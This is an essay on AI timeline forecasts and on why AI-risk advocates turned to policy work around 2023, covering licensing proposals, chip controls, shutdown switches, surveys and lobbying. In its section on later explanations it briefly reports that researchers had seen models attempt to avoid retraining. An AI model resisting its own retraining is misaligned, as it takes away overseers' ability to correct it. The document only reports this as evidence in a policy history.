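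A 2022 result had a more confusing effect on timelines. Researchers at DeepMind showed that companies had been training models on too little data for their size. Cotra had fixed the size of her transformative model by comparison with the brain, so the result meant that it would need more training data and arrive later. A reader objected that a more efficient way to improve models could only bring the date forward. Both can be right, because the result raised the computation needed to train a model of a given size but lowered the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

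In hindsight, even 2040 may have been too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 blog post, concludes that Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of chips but badly wrong about research. She had expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had said that she spent the least time on that part of the model. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power grew about 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 times. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap at issue, takes about 12 years at a constant 10.7 times a year, compared with about 22 years at 3.6 times.

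### Others shortened their forecasts and still disagreed

Other forecasts from 2022 varied widely. On 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2028 for a weak form of artificial general intelligence and 2040 for a stronger one. The same day, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave about a 21% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050.

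Surveys of AI researchers produced later dates than Metaculus. Such surveys usually ask for the year by which an event has a given chance of happening. One described in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* asked experts for 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each of 32 AI milestones. In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2059, according to Epoch AI. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports that the expected wait was about 30% shorter when AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, which would put the date in the late 2040s.

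Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. Forecasts about jobs can be later than forecasts about tasks because people often doubt that society would let machines take over every job they could do.

By 2026 nearly everyone had shortened their timelines. Ord notes that over five years the average forecast on Metaculus had dropped from about 50 years away to about 5. He put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, but his 80% interval ran from 3 years away to 100.

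Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, had shorter timelines. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He also forecasts a nearer milestone, when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his median for this milestone as mid-2028, moved up from late 2029.

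The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and explained a simpler way of reaching them. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would come when programmers were about 20 times as fast. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 times the original speed to 19 times, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting figure is the weak point. One study had measured programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though the researchers thought this too low. Employees of the AI company Anthropic put their own figure at about 4 times. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same method gives nearly four years.

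The group also found that AI had progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay a successful law might cause.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
| 2020 | Cotra's model | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | 50% by 2052 |
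| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2040 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2059 |
| 2025 | Metaculus, as quoted by Berger and Oehlsen | Artificial general intelligence | 50% by June 2033 |
| 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030 |
| 2026 | Ord | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 |

The events in the table differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

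### What a nearer date does to the case for waiting

In the earlier model of acting or waiting, an advocate could promote a doubtful policy at once for an expected 28 units of good, or study it first and risk losing the chance to act. The probability of still having that chance was *q*. Timelines give a rough way to estimate it. Suppose that studying the policy and getting it passed takes ten years, that the chance ends when transformative AI arrives, and that AI is equally likely to arrive in each year if it has not come already. If the median arrival is *M* years away, then

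*q* = 0.5^(10/*M*).

| Median arrival | *q* | Value of waiting if study always gives the answer | If it does so half the time | If it does so a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years away | 0.79 | 47.6 | 34.9 | 28.6 |
| 18 years away | 0.68 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| 8 years away | 0.42 | 25.2 | 18.5 | 15.1 |

The three rows correspond roughly to Cotra's median in 2020, her median in 2022 and the Metaculus median in 2025. An advocate who is sure to learn the answer should wait in the first two cases and act only in the third, where waiting is worth less than 28. If study gives an answer only a quarter of the time, waiting is barely better than acting at 30 years and worse at 18. Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that years of research had produced little agreement, which suggests the last column is closer to the truth.

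These numbers are very crude. Cotra, for example, never thought AI was equally likely to arrive in each year. In 2020 her model gave only an 8% chance by 2030, so *q* for the following ten years was about 0.92, not 0.79. A straight line between her 2022 figures of 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036 gives a *q* of about 0.78 for the ten years from 2022, which is almost exactly the break-even point with weak learning. So her own probabilities comfortably favored waiting in 2020, but by 2022 they made the case for it doubtful without ruling it out.

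The calculation also overstates the risk that waiting adds. An advocate who acts at once still needs time to get a law passed, and AI might arrive during that time too. If legislation takes five of the ten years, both advocates face that delay, and waiting adds only the five years of study. An advocate who is sure to learn the answer should then wait even if the median is 8 years away.

An advocate's chance can also end before AI arrives, if officials lose interest or somebody else gets a different law passed first. Policy might also change when AI arrives. A reader of Cotra's update pointed out that governments have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and that they could easily control chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that ignored it would look very wrong.

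Most importantly, a nearer date changes *q* but does not make a policy more likely to be good. A policy that does more harm than good on average does so however soon AI arrives. Someone who doubted in 2019 that a licensing law would help had no reason to support it in 2022 just because less time was left.

### Was GPT-3 the trigger?

GPT-3 came out in May 2020, but the policy proposals came only in spring 2023, and ignorance of the research doesn't explain the delay. Amodei, one of the three researchers whose judgement Karnofsky had relied on in 2016, co-wrote both the scaling paper and the GPT-3 paper. In July 2021 Muehlhauser listed GPT-3, OpenAI's other work on scaling and Open Philanthropy's reports on timelines among the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. He thought recent work had made things slightly clearer, but not enough to show which goals were reliably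 good, so he still advised people to prepare.

Cotra was unsure whether moving her dates around within that range should change many decisions. She thought the biggest effect on her own behaviour would probably be to make her speak more forcefully about urgency when recruiting people for AI safety or policy. That same month, the head of the Long-Term Future Fund was still pointing to the lack of good concrete requests to make of governments, a problem that expecting AI ten years earlier did not necessarily solve.

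People may have been slow to revise their timelines. Cotra noted that she had a reason to change her mind too little, since a big revision would make others doubt her earlier judgement. Anyone with the same worry might have taken years to adjust fully to GPT-3. Shorter timelines also meant that each further year of preparation used up a larger share of the time left, so they probably made people readier to act when an opportunity came. But gradual changes of mind would have spread the proposals out from 2020 onwards. An event that officials and voters noticed, such as the release of ChatGPT, better explains why so many proposals came within a few months.

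GPT-3 gave the Future of Life Institute a useful example for its campaign in Brussels, but the campaign did not depend on a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. In 2022, another reader of Cotra's update called GPT-3 a warning shot that people had ignored, and predicted that nobody would seriously call for regulation until artificial general intelligence had arrived. The public had mostly ignored GPT-3 over the previous two years, but the prediction proved wrong within months.

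### Haste can make policy worse

People who expect AI soon have less time to check whether a law will work. In the model, suppose that a hurried draft has a 50% chance of being good instead of 60%. Acting at once is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 units.

Waiting is better if study would restore the original odds, even when the median is 8 years away and study gives an answer only a quarter of the time, because waiting is still worth about 15 units. A fairly small loss of quality can therefore cancel the advantage of acting sooner.

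A policy can also be good on one timeline and bad on another. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the restrictions will have held China back during the years that mattered most. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and it might even be ahead. Ord says that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. If he is right, not knowing when transformative AI will arrive makes it harder to know whether a policy will help or harm.

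A commenter on Ord's essay, who sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, is less worried. The commenter thinks work aimed at short timelines is usually useful, and seldom very harmful, if timelines turn out to be longer. That seems right for safety research or training, where the worst outcome is often some wasted effort. It is less convincing for laws, which may stay in force for decades after the forecast behind them has proved wrong.

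Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only hurried and blunt responses will be left. He therefore wants governments to do much more to prepare for an early arrival, without waiting for certainty. He also wants some of the people already working on AI risk to take on projects that need five or ten years to produce results. A legislator who took this advice would look for measures that help if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and do little harm if it arrives in 2038. Export controls with a mandatory review every few years might qualify.

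## What changed the minds of people who had advised patience?

On 17 April 2023 Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance grants published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), a list of things the American government could do that he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. He had been unable to write such a list in 2020. He quoted his own remark from two years before that it was difficult to know which goals would clearly improve those odds. "Much has changed since then," he wrote, but he didn't explain what had changed.

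Others who had avoided AI policy, or watched their colleagues avoid it, gave longer explanations. Some wrote in the winter of 2022–23, while opinion was shifting, and others in 2024 or later, when they could cite reasons that nobody had in April 2023.

### Twelve ideas, none of them finished

Most of Muehlhauser's ideas concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and the chips that companies train them on. The ideas fall into eight groups.

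- Chips and computing clusters: The government would track the most advanced chips and require a licence to bring large numbers of them together. The chips would also have security features, so that officials could check whether owners were obeying the rules, limit how the chips worked together or even shut them down remotely. Makers could add some of these features to chips already in use by updating their software, though features built into the silicon would be harder to tamper with.
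- Licences and tests for frontier models: Developers would need a licence to build one and would have to test its safety strictly, with an independent auditor doing part of the work. The government would also control exports of these models to any country, and some access to them over the internet, because people can use a large model's answers to train a small one that performs about as well.
- Information security: Developers would have to protect frontier models from theft, even during training, and the government would fund research on better defences.
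- Research: The government would pay for specific kinds of work on testing models, understanding what happens inside them, and alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Muehlhauser warned that loosely defined funding could make models more capable faster than it made them safe.
- Incident reports: Developers would report certain accidents and near misses, as airlines do, and a regulator could keep many of the reports confidential.
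- Liability: The law would make clear when developers must pay for physical or financial harm, including harm from careless security or from a model's own actions.
- Antitrust: A narrow exemption would let rival developers work together on safety and security.
- Emergency shutdown: Large clusters would have a power switch that is not connected to any network. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres had none.

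Some of these ideas depend on others. A licence for large clusters achieves little if a company can train its model on undeclared chips, and officials can't easily enforce security rules if they don't know who is building frontier models.

In a long footnote on policies he had left out, Muehlhauser answered some of the questions Flynn had considered open in 2017. He weakly opposed more government money for AI research and chip factories. He guessed that a national research cloud, which would give researchers publicly funded computing power, would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI and teach more people to train dangerously large models. He thought tighter copyright rules for training data might gain some time, but gave them low priority.

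His answer about government money was new. A year earlier he had weakly favoured such spending, and he said that more analysis could change his mind back. Anyone who had lobbied for chip subsidies on his advice in April 2022 would have had reason to regret it by April 2023, which is almost exactly the situation Flynn had warned about.

Muehlhauser said the opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares. He warned that any of the twelve ideas could do more harm than good, even if he was right about the overall situation. As far as he knew, nobody had worked one out in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately, though experts had begun drafting. He wrote that the post should not convince anyone. But he asked readers with useful skills, contacts or money to fill in a form if they wanted to develop the ideas or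 advocate for them, which was a departure from his advice in 2021.

Some readers thought he had gone much too far. In comments that a reader copied into the discussion below *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (Lizka, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen said that security features on chips would amount to complete surveillance of computers and drive a lot of activity underground. That had been one of Karnofsky's own worries in 2016.

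### Karnofsky was still nervous in February

Muehlhauser said that his opinions rested on a picture of the situation similar to Karnofsky's. Yet seven weeks earlier, Karnofsky had drawn a more cautious conclusion from that picture. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 24 February, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he was "honestly nervous" about most ways that governments could get involved in developing or regulating AI. His first suggestion to them was to avoid premature actions.

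He gave three reasons. First, people still knew very little about the situations that would matter most. Second, governments were "stickier" than companies, because they find it much harder to drop rules that no longer make sense, so he wanted them to keep their options open. This is the lock-in argument, almost unchanged since 2017. Third, he thought governments were too inclined to treat AI as a competition with other countries and too slow to see it as a danger to everyone.

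Karnofsky added in a footnote that even a very influential person will find it much harder to predict what a government will end up doing than what a company will. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy had wanted a seat on OpenAI's board while it avoided legislation.

A month earlier, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), a post on Cold Takes, had described how warnings about AI can backfire. Listeners must first accept that AI could be extremely powerful, and then that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The first idea is easier to grasp, so they may accept it, miss the second, and hurry to make sure that the right people build powerful AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several important cases, though he felt he should not give examples. He was especially worried about national security officials.

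Even so, he was already willing to put public pressure on companies. In the same essay, he wrote that it was "not too early" to spread the message that AI developers should show that a potentially dangerous system is safe before they release it. He imagined that companies would first commit to this voluntarily, and that governments could later turn these commitments into regulations and treaties.

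The February essay also gave a short list of things governments could do at little risk: fund alignment research through two American agencies that together spent over $10 billion a year, help companies with information security, and hire people who understood the most serious dangers. The first two are also on Muehlhauser's list. The two men differed mainly over compulsion. Muehlhauser wanted licences, compulsory audits and export controls, while Karnofsky wanted governments to keep the option of regulating later.

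Between the two posts, OpenAI released GPT-4, and *Time* magazine published an article calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs. Muehlhauser referred to both. These events may have changed his mind, or he and Karnofsky may have disagreed all along. Neither wrote publicly about the difference.

Karnofsky later told 80,000 Hours that he was so interested in safety standards partly because they mattered "no matter what risk you're worried about". If so, people can support them without agreeing on which risk is greatest, which would partly answer the old objection that nobody knew which policies would help. But he was talking about standards in general, and a badly designed one can still do harm.

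### The subject people avoided

Some people had begun to reconsider before officials showed much interest. Katja Grace led AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers about timelines. On 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had strangely neglected the idea of slowing it down. In Grace's account, they readily agreed that one should not speed it up, but tended to answer "of course not" to anything more active and think no further. Grace accepted another writer's description of this as a "quasi-taboo".

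Slowing AI is a broader aim than passing a law. It could include persuading researchers to work on something safer or getting companies to agree on when they would pause. Grace asked people to put as much effort into slowing AI as they put into technical alignment, where they seemed to find enormous difficulties exciting. She did not endorse any particular measure.

The reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI overlap with those in the four documents that advised waiting, but are more varied. Some expected a slowdown to hit the United States and the most careful companies hardest. Others thought regulators would be too ignorant to write useful rules. Many people in AI safety also had friends at the AI companies and felt that campaigning against the companies' work would be a betrayal. A few admitted to more personal motives, such as hoping that advanced AI would arrive in time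 to save them from dying of ageing, or finding it painful to side with opponents of technology. The four documents contain little about these personal motives, so they may not give all the reasons people waited.

Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A bacteria, which cause about 500,000 deaths a year. According to Grace, the American drug regulator banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban shows that governments can hold back a technology for decades, but it also illustrates what Flynn and Karnofsky feared, since it may have led to many deaths before it was lifted.

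She answered the worry about an arms race with a series of simple games. In the ordinary version, each of two sides decides whether to build weapons. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each side therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then added a 50% chance that if anybody builds, everyone loses 10 units in a disaster. The first side's average results become:

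| | Other side builds | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now each side should copy the other. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, which Grace said she had made up. Let *p* be the chance of disaster and *L* the loss it causes. Against a rival who holds back, building is worth

(1 − *p*) × 10 − *pL* − 1 units.

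With Grace's loss of 10 units, this is positive whenever *p* is below 45%, and most AI researchers put the danger far lower. But Grace also pointed out that human extinction is a much greater loss than it is in her numbers. If *p* is only 5%, building alone is no longer worthwhile once *L* is above 170 units, a modest figure for human extinction.

But if the rival is already building, joining in is the better choice whenever *p* is below 90%, no matter how large *L* is, because a second builder adds no danger in this game. The game therefore supports an agreement between rivals much more strongly than it supports one country stopping alone. In reality, a second builder probably does add danger, because it leaves both sides less time to be careful.

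Grace had been arguing about this with people for many months, starting well before ChatGPT. People seemed to her to move towards her view as they talked, though she did not say that her arguments caused the shift. She also stressed that she saw only a small part of a large community and that things might be different in Washington.

### Giving up on a technical solution in time

Grace joked that the community had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, given up because it was hard, and still dismissed coordinating a lot of people as delusional. Others had noticed this too. In *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a forum discussion from April 2022, one contributor asked how poor the chances of alignment had to be before recommending other work made sense, and complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)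 could have told everyone else to try something different but had not.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later, a more ambitious version of Muehlhauser's emergency switch.

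MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, and around 2003 it turned to making such AI safe. In December 2020 it reported that the research programme it had begun three years earlier had "largely failed". MIRI said it moved into policy mainly because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope of persuading people, since its recent efforts to do so had gone better than expected.

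The sequence of events suggests that both reasons were necessary. MIRI had lost most of its hope in its own research by the end of 2020, but it spent the next two years looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views. It turned to governments only after the public response of 2023. Its pessimism still mattered, as one defender of the strategy made clear in the discussion below the announcement, writing that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that alignment would come too late.

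Not everybody at MIRI agreed with the choice. One staff member thought MIRI should help with a policy push in the short term but keep a substantial focus on research, and she expected to achieve more by influencing AI companies than by seeking major regulation in the next one to three years. An outside reader thought MIRI was giving up too early. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried to develop original approaches to alignment, many with the same assumptions, and so considered their failure weak evidence that the problem was too hard.

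MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly repeated the two reasons. By that December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research.

This kind of despair does not explain Muehlhauser's list. He said he was more agnostic than Yudkowsky was in his *Time* article about how likely the danger was and how easily people could reduce it. He also wanted the government to pay for alignment research, which would make little sense if he had given up on it.

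### Half of the experts

The day after he published his list, Muehlhauser added a paragraph defending regulation in general. He thought that the United States usually regulates too much, but that "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" was justified when "50% of the experts" on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. He later narrowed this to the experts who had answered a survey, but the copy on the forum has the earlier wording.

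His figure matches AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Grace helped to run. The researchers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, they received 738 responses (a 17% response rate), some of them incomplete.

For one survey question, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median respondent gave the "extremely bad" outcome 5%. Nearly half (48%) gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it 0%.

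"Half of the experts" is a fair summary if a 10% chance counts as reasonable. The low response rate is a bigger problem. On the extreme assumption that nobody who stayed silent was worried, only about 350 of the people contacted, or 8%, gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the invitations did not mention AI risk and that the surveyors usually offered payment, which should have attracted some people with no special interest in danger.

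Smaller groups in the survey also answered two more specific questions. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people failed to control AI. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one way this could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the gap, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

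AI Impacts had asked the main question in 2016 too, so it is possible to see how much expert opinion had moved.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% |
| Respondents who gave it 50% or more | 3% | 9% |
| Respondents who wanted society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 69% |

The median researcher was no more worried than in 2016. Muehlhauser could have cited the same median in 2021, when he was still advising people to prepare, so this finding probably didn't change his mind. He added it afterwards and probably meant it mainly as a justification for readers who disliked regulation. The growing minority of very worried researchers, and the larger majority in favour of safety research, did weaken one of Karnofsky's original fears, that talk of regulation would turn the whole field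 hostile.

The survey may have had more effect through the press. It closed four months before ChatGPT's release, but *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and other publications cited it in 2023. Their readers would have included officials who had never heard of AI Impacts.

### People began to ask for ideas

Muehlhauser wrote that he published his list when he did because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI and the discussion that followed. He did not say who they were. Some were probably officials or their advisers, but others may have been donors or people looking for a cause to lobby for. He also observed that politics sometimes shifts quickly and unexpectedly, and had recently done so.

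MIRI described the same change in more detail. Its members already expected advanced AI fairly soon, but GPT-4 and the model behind the first version of ChatGPT impressed some of them more than they had expected. The reaction outside the field surprised them more, and MIRI would not have predicted it at the start of 2023. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Later that year, MIRI's chief executive attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

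Public attention is the best supported of the possible causes. Muehlhauser mentioned it at the time, MIRI did so within a year, and the March 2023 survey of longtermists' goals included a note about newly opened policy windows. Public attention also explains the timing, unlike despair or gradual changes in forecasts.

Part of the old argument for silence also no longer applied, because by April 2023 governments had noticed AI and one more list of policies would hardly have alerted them. People with ideas had reason to hurry, because officials might soon lose interest or commit to something else. These changes reduced the downside of suggesting a licensing law without making the law more likely to work.

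Klevanoff and Moss warned that others would advise officials if longtermists did not. Neither Muehlhauser nor Karnofsky gave this as a reason to speak up, though it would have been a natural one. MIRI came a little closer when it said that this might be a critical time to set precedents, but it meant laying groundwork for a future in which the public was more alarmed. Fear of being replaced may have influenced people in private, but they published almost nothing that shows it.

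### Chips as something to regulate

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. Muehlhauser suggested that the government could use the controls' technical threshold to decide which chips to track. He also saw the controls as a model for international regulation, in which the United States would adopt an effective policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join.

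Parson had described the difficulty of defining AI in a rule. The chip controls offered a way around this because advanced chips are physical objects that officials can count, only a few companies can make them, and a developer needs many of them to train a frontier model. In Parson's comparison, this puts AI closer to nuclear power than to home gene-editing.

It is less clear that the controls changed anyone's mind. Muehlhauser saw advantages and disadvantages in them. His main argument in their favour was that some of his other ideas might need them to work, for example because they could preserve a unified supply chain to which governments could later attach safety rules. Karnofsky did not mention them in his February essay, four months after they came in. The controls probably made it easier to say what a good AI policy would look like, at least for people already considering one.

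### Explanations from later years

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest explanation in 2025, when Berger and Oehlsen listed four changes since the funder's early days. AI had advanced quickly, and annual spending on AI data centres had grown nearly tenfold between 2015 and 2024, to more than $200 billion. Experts and company leaders had come to agree more about the worst risks. Researchers had begun to observe some of the predicted misbehaviour in real models, including attempts to avoid retraining. Since ChatGPT, governments had come to see AI as central to their rivalry with one another.

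These are good reasons for a funder to act in 2025, but only some of them could have influenced Muehlhauser in April 2023. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a joint statement on the risk of extinction that May, after he had published his list. Most of the evidence of models resisting retraining came even later. Rapid progress and the growing rivalry between governments were already obvious by April, though Karnofsky had treated the rivalry as a reason to be careful about approaching governments.

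Berger and Oehlsen also mentioned well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts, which they attributed to AI's growing economic importance. They presented it as something that happened along the way and did not say it had persuaded the funder to support policy work.

Karnofsky gave another explanation. In Wiblin's summary of their conversation, people who worked on AI safety used to spend most of their time theorising or trying to make others care, and they now have plenty of concrete work to do. This is plausible and fits the growth in jobs that 80,000 Hours reported. But Karnofsky was describing careers in general, and he was looking back as an employee of Anthropic, one of the companies that the new laws would regulate.

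Several of these accounts include shorter timelines, usually as background. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was nine years. Muehlhauser's post doesn't say when he expected transformative AI, but he had turned against subsidies partly because they would probably bring it sooner, so he evidently valued the extra time. Expecting AI soon may have made him readier to publish, but it would not have helped him decide what to propose.

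### The reasoning nobody published

Two years after reporting that experienced people agreed on hardly any goals, Muehlhauser tentatively supported twelve. He must have heard or read something in between that made these twelve look better than the alternatives. He said they had received far more scrutiny than his post showed, but he did not say who had scrutinised them or what those people had found. He also credited "recent analyses" with changing his mind about subsidies, without naming them.

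The survey of longtermists' goals might have filled part of the gap. Rethink Priorities, the think tank that ran it, sent it to 229 people it believed knew the subject well, and Muehlhauser referred his readers to it. But readers had to request access to a summary of the results, according to *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, though Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request.

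Muehlhauser may not have become much more confident. He still thought that any of the twelve policies could do more harm than good, as he had thought about most policies in 2021. He may have decided that, because people were asking, a tentative answer was now better than none. This is a guess, but it fits his caveats better than the idea that research had settled the question. A reader named Vasco Grilo asked under the forum copy of the list whether Open Philanthropy planned to share any of its reasoning, but nobody in the discussion replied.

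## What kinds of advocacy followed in 2023?

When Muehlhauser called for people to promote his ideas in April 2023, few people in AI governance had experience with advocacy. That spring, Akash Wasil, who worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked others in the field about approaching Congress. The vast majority of them had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

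By the end of 2023, people who feared an AI catastrophe were briefing officials, lobbying for a licensing law, signing open letters and protesting outside offices. They disagreed about whether to persuade companies and officials in private or to put public pressure on them.

### Meetings in congressional offices

Wasil had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington in May and June. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath), a written conversation with another forum user. He was helping the Center for AI Safety respond to a government request for comments on AI accountability, and wanted to know what staffers thought of licensing the most advanced AI systems. He sent them a short mass email and was impressed by how many replied.

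He had expected more scepticism about extinction. The staffers were mostly grateful that somebody would explain what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. They also asked how to regulate AI without losing to China. Many seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that someone else was.

About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or helping to lead work on someone else's. Wasil counted about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thought finding such people was probably most of what the trip achieved.

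Many staffers asked to see a draft bill, but Wasil didn't have one. He was working on a paper of more than 20 pages. Flynn had wanted people in government ready to act once researchers knew what to ask for. But a commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* knew of someone who had been gaining influence in government and left to do research because the AI governance community had hardly any requests to make.

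Another commenter, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, warned that the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit. The commenter thought committee chairs and the lobbyists close to them do most of the work on bills. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important. His warm reception therefore shows that staffers were curious, but it is weak evidence of whether a licensing bill could pass.

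He had consulted 10 to 20 people before going. Most found the idea important but confusing, several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. Stopping because of one objection would have let any single adviser veto the plan. Rumours later spread that he had acted unilaterally, and he wished he had circulated his reasoning in writing.

Other advocates soon followed Wasil. In October, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded groups had appeared within months, most with links to effective altruism. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, published opinion polls and had already met two dozen lawmakers. Another, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. The Center for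 AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

### A bill to license AI developers

Thomas Larsen, a former technical safety researcher, founded the Center for AI Policy in 2023 to lobby for a bill that Wasil helped draft. Wasil also introduced him to sympathetic staffers. The bill would create a federal authority to license the development of the most advanced AI and monitor the hardware used for it. Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harm. The authority could shut down frontier AI development in a clear emergency.

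The Center for AI Policy said in its founding announcement that it would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, while many other organisations were developing ideas and gathering influence for later use. It would also tell policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction. Its founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and they wanted to build a "stop button" before it was needed. Larsen (2023) told a federal advisory committee in October that he hoped for appropriate action "in the coming months".

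The centre started with three staff, and its first funding came from private donors and a grant programme called Lightspeed Grants. It was short of money from the beginning and has since closed.

In a letter published in October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, also asked for licences. They supported a tiered federal system like the one that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed. The two groups argued that one system could deal with both the harm AI was already doing and the catastrophes it might cause later. Congress did not pass a licensing law that year.

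### A sentence that rivals could sign

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

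The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that he wanted the public to know "what the stakes are". The statement proposed no policy, so people could sign it without agreeing on a remedy, and executives could sign it without promising to change anything. This avoided the old worry about asking for the wrong law, but the statement drew wide attention to AI's power, which Flynn had thought might be bad in itself.

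Wasil had helped write the sentence without expecting much from it, but he found it useful in meetings with staffers. By December he thought it had done more than 100 times as much good as many of his other projects. He gave no calculation, but the sentence may well have helped, because a staffer who has never heard of a visitor's employer will probably have heard of the head of OpenAI.

### Six months, or indefinitely

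The Future of Life Institute had asked for much more two months earlier. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

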